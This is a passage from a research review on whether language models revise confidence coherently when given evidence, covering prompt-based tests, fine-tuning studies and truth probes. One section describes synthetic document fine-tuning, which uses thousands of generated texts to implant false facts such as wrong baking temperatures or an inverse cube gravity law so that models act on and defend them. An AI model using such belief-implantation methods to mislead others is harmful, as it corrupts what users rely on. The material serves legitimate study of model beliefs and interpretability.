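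The two-step questions of Matta and colleagues have a similar problem. The researchers supplied the answer to the first step, for example that Anna's city is Lille, and this answer is a premise, not a consequence. Besides checking for falls in confidence, they tested the product rule, under which confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first. With repeated sampling, the two sides differed by 0.26 on average. But the rule holds only if there is a single route to the answer. Someone who gives a probability of 0.9 to Paris and 0.1 to Lille, and knows that both cities are in France, is certain that Anna is in France. The product for the route through Lille is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so this person would violate the rule by 0.9 despite being coherent.

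### Single sentences that raise or lower a claim

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked for the probability of the same claim with no added sentence, with a sentence meant to make it more likely, and with one meant to make it less likely, each in a separate conversation. The sentences came from a dataset in which people read a caption and a claim about the scene, then wrote one sentence of each kind. For example, wet ground suggests rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The added sentences are loose evidence for or against the claim, not consequences of it.

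The study covered 15 configurations (models with particular settings), from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all 15, confidence moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's confidence rose by 25.9 points after a strengthening sentence and fell by 24.7 after a weakening one.

Individual answers were less reliable. A strengthening sentence lowered confidence in 14% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 17% for OLMo-2-7B and 6.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Counting both kinds of sentence, the share of moves in the wrong direction ranged from 5.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning to 24.8% for Xing4.0-29B.

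Some of these reversals are noise. When Jhang repeated the same prompt, Qwen3-8B's two answers differed by 9.6 points on average. In every configuration except OLMo-2-7B, at least 47% of the reversals were 10 points or less. GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated answers differed by only 2.3 points, so noise can explain its reversals only where the true change was small.

Other reversals may come from errors in the dataset. When its creators checked it, they judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening. A model's response can also reasonably differ from what the sentence's writer intended. In one scene, children watched a soda bottle in a backyard game. Adding the strengthening sentence, which said that the bottle was "launched into the air", lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's confidence from 90% to 5%. Jhang suggests that the model interpreted this as a toy rocket launch instead of someone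 throwing a bottle by hand. A strict consequence would leave no such room for interpretation.

How the models were asked for probabilities also affected the number of reversals. Direct questions often produced answers near 0 or 100%, and a model that starts at 100% can't go any higher. So Jhang also asked for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. This gave fewer extreme values, but the share of strengthening sentences that lowered confidence rose to 34% for Qwen3-8B and 41% for OLMo-2-7B. It stayed at 6.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The small models therefore appeared far more irrational under the second method than under the first.

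### Fact or hearsay

Jhang introduced each added sentence in two ways: "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations, confidence moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less after the second wording. For OLMo-2-7B, strengthening sentences raised confidence by 14.4 points when the prompt presented them as facts, but by only 4.7 points when it presented them as hearsay.

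Moves in the wrong direction also became more common in all seven configurations for which Jhang compared the two rates (from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, for example). Lower trust in hearsay would not explain this by itself, because it would only make the models move less in the same direction. The increase could be sensible, since what a person chooses to say can itself be a clue, as with the teacher who said that "some" students passed. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may hint that the speaker doubts the statement, but did not test this.

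Some of the reversals are harder to defend. In one scene with two college football players, the weakening sentence said that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B gave the claim 80% without this sentence, 0% when the prompt presented it as a fact, and 100% when "someone said" it. A reader may well ignore such a silly remark, but it is no reason to become certain of the claim.

### How far confidence should move

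Jhang's material shows which way confidence should go but not how far. To get a standard for the size of a change, other researchers use the model's own probabilities. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with text in which a writer names a favourite author and mentions a taste in books. Suppose a model considers "William Shakespeare" twice as likely as "Jane Austen" to be the favourite. The writer then says, "I prefer reading social observers." Suppose the model finds that sentence four times as likely from a fan of Austen as from a fan of Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, the new ratio is the old ratio multiplied by the ratio of these likelihoods:

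2 × 1/4 = 1/2

Austen should now be twice as likely as Shakespeare. Imran and colleagues compare such changes on a logarithmic scale. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the expected and observed updates are

expected = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed = ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

In the example, the expected update is ln(1/4) = −1.39. If the model's ratio fell only from 2 to 1, the observed update is −0.69, which is in the right direction but half as large as expected. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over many such comparisons, here 6,460 for each model.

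The coefficient rose with model size, from 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions, so the trend may not hold for today's chatbots. Lukas Fluri and colleagues had found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because Fluri's group measured the size of the errors, which can penalise models for confident predictions.

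Correlation ignores scale, so the coefficient can be high even when a model's updates are far too small or too large. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would score 1. Every model tested moved too little. The largest, a Qwen 2.5 model, had a coefficient of 0.74 but moved on average only about half as far as its own likelihoods required, and only 76% of its updates were in the right direction.

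Such updating may also get worse during a long exchange. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same kind of correlation in games with hidden information. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much better than their stated beliefs did, but the updating worsened as the games went on.

The coefficient would not work well for strict consequences, because it uses the probability of a piece of *text*. If Anna is in Paris, the probability that she is in France is 1, but writers rarely follow "Anna is in Paris" with "She is in France", since readers already know that. The addition is more natural after "Anna is in Cergy", because fewer readers have heard of that French town. A model that has learned these habits could reasonably lower the probability of Paris relative to that of Cergy when "She is in France" is added to the prompt.

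Asking a model to state all the numbers avoids this, but it can make the test too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude state their confidence before and after seeing evidence, along with the likelihoods needed to calculate the change. Their final confidence was close to the calculated value. But in another part of the study, more than 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite, because the model assigned the evidence zero probability if the claim was false. The calculated confidence is then always 100%, so a model that answers 95% or more, as both usually did, will be close to it.

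Following Bayes' theorem more closely does not always give better answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each update deviated from the Bayesian one, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, and others seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the tasks than exact Bayesian calculation, which suggests that the models' probabilities described the world poorly. For example, if a model greatly overestimates how strongly a French phrasebook points to Paris, an exact calculation will carry that error into the result, while a cautious rule of thumb may reduce it.

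This is a fair defence of a model that changes its confidence too much or too little when the added statement only loosely supports the claim, but it doesn't justify a drop in confidence when the claim strictly implies the statement. If Anna is in Paris, she is certainly in France, so the model doesn't have to estimate that probability. It may misjudge how likely she was to be in France at all, but that affects only how much its confidence rises.

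### What a clean experiment would look like

A clean test would start with a claim and a consequence that are both uncertain, so that confidence can rise. Suppose a prompt describes Anna's travel habits, and the model's confidence is 0.30 for Paris and 0.60 for France when asked in separate conversations. The researcher then asks about Paris again in new conversations, adding one sentence to each.

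| Added sentence | What a coherent reasoner would do | What a fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer 0.30 again | Random variation |
| Anna is in France, given as a known fact | Rise to 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 | A violation of the updating rule, if the other checks are passed |
| Someone said that Anna is in France | Usually rise, but possibly fall | The model takes the vagueness as a clue |
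| If Anna is in Paris, she is in France | Stay at 0.30 | The model had overlooked the implication |
| An irrelevant truth, such as the boiling point of water | Stay at 0.30 | Any extra sentence lowers its confidence |

The researcher also needs to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether a person in Paris must be in France. If it answers no, a fall in confidence reflects a missing fact about geography. The researcher can also ask how likely it is that Anna is in France after the prompt has stated that she is. If the model still answers 0.50, it has not taken the statement into account, and its confidence that she is in Paris could reasonably fall.

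Each prompt needs to be repeated many times. Jhang found that Qwen3-8B's repeated answers differed by 9.6 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points if the answers are roughly normally distributed. With 20 answers to each prompt, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a six-point fall. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the standard error would be 0.6 points.

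The clearest violation would be if a model that passes both checks became less confident after the known fact, but its confidence didn't change after the irrelevant truth or the bare implication. If the irrelevant truth lowers confidence just as much, the added sentence is probably distracting the model, as seems to have happened with GPT-3.5. Nor would it be a success if both sentences raised confidence equally, since the model would be reacting to the presence of a fact rather than its content.

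If confidence falls after both the known fact and the hearsay, the model may be treating every sentence in a prompt as something a person chose to say. The researcher could test this by describing a source that has no choice, such as a phone that automatically reports the country it is in and nothing else. The phone would report "France" whether Anna was in Paris or Lyon, so the wording would give no hint about the city. If confidence no longer falls when the phone is the source, that would suggest the model was interpreting the conversation sensibly. If it still falls, the drop would be much harder to justify.

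When an implication takes some work to see, such as that a month with a Friday the 13th must begin on a Sunday, one more prompt is needed that states both the implication and the consequence. Anna's aunt had miscounted the days, so she seemed to violate the rule when she learned the consequence. Her confidence would have risen if she had first ruled out a month that has a Friday the 13th but doesn't begin on a Sunday. The fair comparison is therefore between a prompt that states only the implication and one that states both, because the second adds only that the consequence is true.

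The size of the change would also be informative. Jhang could not say whether the models changed their confidence too much, because loose support doesn't determine how much confidence should change. For a strict consequence, the correct change can be calculated from the model's two starting probabilities. In the Paris example, an answer of 0.35 would obey the updating rule but be too small an increase, and an answer of 0.95 would treat the consequence almost as proof. If the model had initially given Paris a higher probability than France, the formula would give a probability greater than 1, so the researcher would have to report such pairs separately, as violations of the ordering rule.

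## What happens when a model is trained on the consequences of a claim?

A model can also learn that Anna is in France through training. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model processes it together with the question about Paris and can take both into account. In training, a program shows the model a text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of the text slightly more likely. Researchers call this fine-tuning when they do it to a finished model. The program never checks what the model would answer about Paris. That answer changes only if the adjustments happen to affect it too, an effect researchers call generalisation.

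In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) doubt that a little fine-tuning amounts to rational belief revision. Models learn to predict tokens in a fixed collection of texts, which never requires them to revise old beliefs in light of new information. However, they also mention evidence that models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative.

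Learning sentence by sentence can also produce contradictions. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, small models came to accept each sentence according to the share of simulated authors who agreed with it, and so contradicted themselves. Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss Paris place Anna there, and 50% of the texts that discuss France place her in France. A model that learned each share separately would give Paris a probability of 0.7 and France 0.5, even though Anna must be in France if she is in Paris.

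If researchers measure a model's confidence that Anna is in Paris by the probability it gives "Paris" after "Anna is in", training it on the consequence that she is in France could lower that measure almost automatically. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training the model to continue with "France" takes probability away from the other continuations, usually including "Paris". Researchers therefore need to ask about the claim in different words, such as "Is Anna in Paris?"

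### From consequences to the claim

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on facts that follow from a claim and then asked about the claim itself. In one task, they gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos invented names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city giving its distance and direction from known cities, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. Many places are 16,900 km from Sydney, but the statements together identify Paris.

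The researchers then asked the models which city each name stood for, without including the distances in the prompt or letting them write out their reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five. They also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed this task when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of being trained on them. So a model can sometimes connect facts it learned in training that it fails to connect in a prompt, although the researchers chose tasks that would show this and did not let the model reason in writing.

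The models still fell far short of an ideal reasoner, who would be practically certain after 5,000 distances. Their predicted distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, and they did worse on cities within 2,000 km. In another task, the models were trained on outputs of hidden arithmetic functions, such as 6 for an input of 19 when the function was "divide by 3 and round down". They could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable.

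These results fit the updating rule but hardly test it. If City 50337 is Paris, its distance from Sydney follows from geography, apart from some noise that the researchers added. But the name was invented, so the model can't have had much confidence in the claim before training, and that confidence had little room to fall. For most questions, the researchers also used answers about other invented names as their baseline, because the untrained model often refused to answer.

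Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini were trained on descriptions of three fictional chatbots and then had to recognise a chatbot from examples of its behaviour. Only GPT-4o showed evidence of doing so, and only for one of the three.

Training can also make a model act on a much broader claim than the data require. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues taught a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act in general as if it were in the nineteenth century. Being in that century would explain the old names, but so would talking to a user who collects them. When two claims both imply the evidence, a Bayesian can favour one only if they started with different credences. What a model learned earlier seems to play a similar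 role in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

### From the claim to its consequences

Most research changes a model's answer about a claim and checks its answers about the consequences, rather than the reverse. This tests the ordering rule, not the updating rule. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.3 and France 0.6, and researchers train it until it gives Paris 0.95. The probability of France must then be at least 0.95. If the training changed only the answer about Paris, France is still at 0.6, which violates the ordering rule.

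Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tried this on models with about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by today's standards. When a model wrongly denied a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they trained it to accept the statement and then asked about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain". The models got the consequence right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the training method, compared with 58% before the correction. After ten corrections in a row, they were right only 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

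Even before any corrections, a model that accepted a claim got its consequence wrong about 14% of the time. Hase and colleagues also found that when a model got the consequence wrong, it rejected the claim, as logic would require, only 16.5% of the time. This result looks much worse than the first partly because the models rarely rejected these claims at all.

Changing one answer also changed others. In a set of 8,642 statements, the most disruptive 5% of changes each turned at least 2,752 right answers into wrong ones. The researchers could not see why a change affected some answers and not others.

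In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that a new fact requires "ripple effects". For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also learn that he is Lily-Rose Depp's sibling. They tested three editing methods, which alter a model's weights to replace a single fact, and counted only edits that had successfully changed the fact itself. Average accuracy on related facts was 38% to 66%. These averages include facts that should have stayed the same, so they don't measure implications alone. On logical consequences for well-known subjects, one method scored 5.5% with GPT-J.

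With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat the editing method ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could then use the fact and the question together, whereas ROME had to edit the weights so that every related answer changed too.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on statements about an artificial world in which people's education affected their likely occupation. They then edited the model and compared its answers with exact Bayesian ones. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. When an edit should have changed a related answer, the model got the new answer right only 1% of the time. A university doesn't strictly imply an occupation, so these failures don't break the ordering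 rule. But the model also failed to accept the new statement about Coates's education when the researchers only added the words "is true".

### Teaching a false fact with thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning gets much better results. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a false claim for granted, and researchers train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages. They then gave the model tasks that didn't mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

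The trained models often relied on the false fact in such tasks. They also usually defended it when another model argued against it, whereas models that had only read the fact in a prompt often gave it up. Absurd facts were harder to teach. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find errors in a text.

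These models may not have worked out all the consequences themselves, because the descriptions the documents were based on included implications of each fact. *New News* (2025) gives some reason to think that spelling out implications matters. Its models drew the implications of a news item much better when the item was in the prompt than after simple fine-tuning on it. Training on questions and answers that the model had written about the news improved the results significantly.

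*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models gave in to repeated objections more easily than models trained on one particular fact.

In a smaller experiment, one researcher trained Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents and measured their confidence with a truth probe. The false facts were wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of calculations depend on where you are. For each false fact, the researcher tested 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, along with their negations. One statement for the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. The table shows average scores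 before and after training.

| False fact | Model | The fact itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3 billion | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cakes | 8 billion | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
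| Calculations | 3 billion | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Calculations | 8 billion | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

Scores for the false facts always rose. In the smaller model, scores for the related statements rose too, but scores for unrelated statements also changed. In the larger model, scores for unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but scores for related statements rose only for the fact about calculations.

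For cakes and the dwarf planet, the larger model's scores fell slightly for both the related statements and their negations. This can't be a coherent change in belief, because a statement and its negation can't both become less likely. The cause may be a general decline in the probe's scores. The larger model's average score for plainly true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while the average for plainly false ones stayed below 0.05. The gap shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78.

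Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap between true and false claims unchanged, so the researcher suspects that training on falsehoods made the model worse at telling them apart. But training on a set of maths problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may be enough to cause the decline.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have measured a model's confidence in an uncertain claim, trained the model only on a true consequence of that claim, and then measured its confidence again. It is therefore unknown how often such training breaks the updating rule. (Fine-tuning can also teach a model to update more accurately on evidence in a prompt, as Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) show in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, but that is a separate question.)

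Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, came closest to testing this. They trained 60 small models on an artificial language for describing the order of 200 objects, with sentences equivalent to "a comes before b". They measured each model's confidence in many sentences, with and without a new sentence, E, in the prompt. Then they trained the models on E and measured again. If training worked like conditionalization, a model's confidence in each sentence would now match its earlier confidence with E in the prompt.

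When the models trained on E alone, they came to accept it, but their other credences became badly incoherent. They did much better when they also kept training on texts they had generated, some from prompts that included E. Their confidence then moved towards the correct values without reaching them, and Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

The published averages cover many sorts of sentences and do not report separately on those that imply E. On its own, a sentence in this language such as "a comes before b" implies only its restatement, "b comes after a". But for a model that is already sure that b comes before c, "a comes before b" also implies "a comes before c". A researcher could train such a model on "a comes before c" and check whether its confidence in "a comes before b" ever fell.

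A test in ordinary language would need the same safeguards as a test with prompts, including a control group of models trained on the same number of irrelevant documents. If thousands of articles said that Anna is in France and none named the city, a model could reasonably become less confident that she is in Paris. Using logs from a phone that only ever reports the country would avoid this problem.

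## Do a model's internal representations respect implication?

A model's answers could break the ordering rule even if its internal states don't. It might represent "Anna is in France" as at least as likely to be true as "Anna is in Paris", and go wrong only when it turns this into a percentage. Truth probes use a model's internal states to score how true it represents a sentence as being. In studies so far, a sentence's score usually rises when the prompt contains a premise that implies it, but scrambled text can move the score almost as much. Nobody seems to have tested whether the scores obey the updating rule.

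### Building a truth probe

To train a truth probe, a researcher records a model's activations in one layer for many sentences labelled true or false. In Llama 3.1 8B, that gives 4,096 numbers per sentence, which define a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If the true sentences mostly lie to one side of the false ones, researchers call the direction from false to true a truth direction.

The simplest way to find it is to subtract the average of the false sentences from the average of the true ones. Suppose there were only two activations, and the averages were (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction is then (2, 0), and the midpoint between the groups is (2, 1). A new sentence at (2.5, 4) lies at (0.5, 3) from the midpoint. Multiplying by the direction gives its position:

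2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1

The logistic function turns this position, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73

Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the direction until these numbers match the true and false labels as closely as possible.

The 0.73 may not be a credence, because doubling the length of the direction would raise the same sentence's score to 0.88. But the length can't change which of two sentences scores higher, so a probe like this could still test whether the Paris sentence scores higher than the France sentence, or whether the Paris sentence's score falls when the France sentence is added to the prompt.

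A probe could find patterns that training never put into the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this by training probes on Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. These probes ranked a true sentence about animals above a false one 50% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on the model with its real weights did so every time.

### Finding a direction without labels

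Researchers who rely on labels can only use sentences whose truth they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a law of probability instead. Its method, contrast-consistent search, runs each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", through the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probabilities that the two answers are true should add up to 1.

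The researchers first subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. Training then minimises the sum of two penalties:

consistency penalty = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]²

confidence penalty = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
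|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe could get a perfect result by giving 0.5 to everything if there were no confidence penalty, or by giving 0 to everything if there were no consistency penalty.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the confidence penalty pushes the probe towards 0.99 during training, even if the model's credence in an answer is 0.6. At best, the method shows which answer a model favours, but not how strongly.

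The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues filled the prompt with wrong answers to other questions, the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. This suggests that a model's internal states can be more reliable than its answers.

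### What happens when a premise is added

The most relevant experiment on implication is in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), who compared a probe's score for a sentence, called the hypothesis, with and without a premise before it. They tested Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OLMo 7B (with and without training to follow instructions), which are all old models now. They found truth directions using class averages, logistic regression, contrast-consistent search and a variant of contrast-consistent search.

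The first dataset, SNLI, contains descriptions of pictures. A prompt might state that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes a picture, and then that "The children are wet" is also correct. Many of these links are looser than strict implication, since SNLI's labels reflect what a typical reader would conclude. The second dataset, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there support the answer that New York's shortest days are in December. Changing the answer to June gives a hypothesis that the premises contradict.

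The *premise effect* is the hypothesis's score with the premise minus its score without it. It should be positive if the premise entails the hypothesis and negative if the premise contradicts it. A wrong-direction score adds up the effects with the opposite sign. The published tables omit the wrong-direction score, so they don't show how often a premise lowered the score of a hypothesis it entailed.

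Four further scores measure consistency. Each is a multiple of the premise effect, and lower is better:

- how far the score moves when random letters replace the premise
- how far it moves when an unrelated premise replaces the real one
- how far a premise marked "incorrect" moves the score in the same direction as one marked "correct", which shouldn't happen if the model takes the prompt at its word
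- how much the score differs between "correct" and "incorrect" premises, which should be zero if the model ignores the label and relies on its own view of the premise

No model can get zero on both of the last two, because they add up to at least 1.

The table shows results for logistic regression probes in the smaller Llama 2 model, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The middle columns give average scores for entailed hypotheses, and the last two give multiples of the premise effect.

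| Dataset | Premises in the probe's training data? | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | Effect of scrambled premise | Effect of unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | No | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Without a premise, the average score was about 0.50, so scores for entailed hypotheses rose on average. Scores for contradicted hypotheses fell to between 0.10 and 0.31. A few of the probes trained without labels showed the opposite pattern, probably because the "true" and "false" ends of their directions were swapped.

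The rise may be smaller than it looks. Schouten and colleagues give one starting average for entailed and contradicted hypotheses combined. In EntailmentBank, the entailed hypotheses are the right answers to science questions, so if the model had already learned some of them, their starting score would have been above 0.50. It is fairer to compare the two versions of the same premise. On EntailmentBank, marking the premise "correct" instead of "incorrect" raised the first probe's score from 0.59 to 0.78. On SNLI, the same change slightly lowered the score of the probe trained without premises.

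For the probes trained without premises, random letters moved the score about as much as a real premise did. The larger Llama 2 model was not consistently better, and in one case scrambled premises had 1.8 times the effect of real ones. However, these figures don't show whether scores rose or fell. Nonsense can't systematically raise the scores of entailed hypotheses and lower those of contradicted ones, so the models were also responding to the premises' content. Irrelevant text adds a lot of noise to the probe scores, as it does to stated confidence.

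Training OLMo to follow instructions made the probe's score in later layers depend more on whether the prompt called the premise correct. This is useful for testing the updating rule, because the test requires a model to accept the added sentence as a fact.

Finally, the researchers edited the activations in layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama 2 model, without changing the prompt. They shifted the representation of a "correct" premise towards the false end of the truth direction. The scores of entailed hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of contradicted hypotheses rose. So a premise's position along this direction partly determines where the model places the hypothesis.

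### The reverse test

These experiments start with a premise and test what it implies. To test the updating rule, a researcher would instead state in a prompt that Anna is in France and check whether the probe's score for "Anna is in Paris" falls.

Schouten and colleagues' method would need few changes. The two sentences in each pair would swap places, one would have to strictly imply the other, and the scrambled and unrelated sentences would serve as controls.

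The researcher could also shift the representation of "Anna is in France" towards false, which gives a more precise prediction than shifting the premise did. Children can be wet without playing in water, so nobody can say how far credence in "The children are wet" should fall when the premise becomes doubtful. But by Jeffrey's rule, the model's credence that Anna is in Paris should fall in proportion to its credence that she is in France. If its credence in France falls from 0.6 to 0.4, for example, its credence in Paris might fall from 0.3 to 0.2. A probe's scale is too arbitrary to check those exact numbers, but as "Anna is in France" approaches the false end of the scale, "Anna is in Paris" should too.

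The choice of probe would matter, because adding text can change the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the directions with and without a relevant passage in four newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that even adding the question "Is the following correct?" can turn the direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees. A probe trained on bare sentences could therefore become less accurate when the consequence appears in the prompt. It would be safer to train the probe on prompts of the same form as those it will be used on.

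### Negation, conjunction and implication

A probe that often misjudges negated sentences is unlikely to be much use for testing implication. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023, using sentences without negation. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on new scientific facts, but 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding several hundred negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

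Bao and colleagues reply that the problem is the model, not the method. They trained probes on plain sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six with the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The bar was low, since success meant only doing better than chance.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, but probes in the middle layers handled them well. Reading too early a layer can't explain the failures in LLaMA 30B, because Levinstein and Herrmann used its last few layers.

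Probes might also respond only to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes for Llama 2 with classifiers given only the words. After training on plain and negated sentences about cities, the classifier scored 50% on negated sentences about Spanish translations, while the probes scored 96% and 99%, so the probes must have picked up something besides wording. The probes did much worse when trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" ones. The word-based classifier got every sentence wrong, and the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, so it may have been following the wording too. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time.

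Conjunctions bear more directly on the ordering rule, because "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" implies each of its parts and should never score higher than either. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts could distinguish true conjunctions from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes also did better than chance on "or" sentences, but the results were notably weaker for three topics.

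However, this does not test the ordering rule. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to every true conjunction and 0.40 to the false conjunction "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Italy". It separates the true conjunctions from the false one perfectly. But if it gives 0.10 to "Dortmund is in Italy", it breaks the rule by scoring the conjunction above one of its parts. Researchers could check for this with the sentences they already have.

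Probes are less accurate when a sentence takes several steps to verify. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities ranked true sentences above false ones only 57% of the time on these longer lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists did so 82% of the time. An ordinary truth probe may therefore fail on consequences that take some counting to check, such as that a month with a Friday the 13th begins on a Sunday.

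Implication itself has received little attention. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) included sentences such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" in tests of Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on definitions, facts about the world, fiction or ethics also worked well on these logical sentences, and probes trained on the logical sentences worked well on the other kinds. This shows that the model represents a description of a valid inference as true. It could still score "Anna is in Paris" higher than "Anna is in France", even though the first implies the second.

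### Does the probe track belief?

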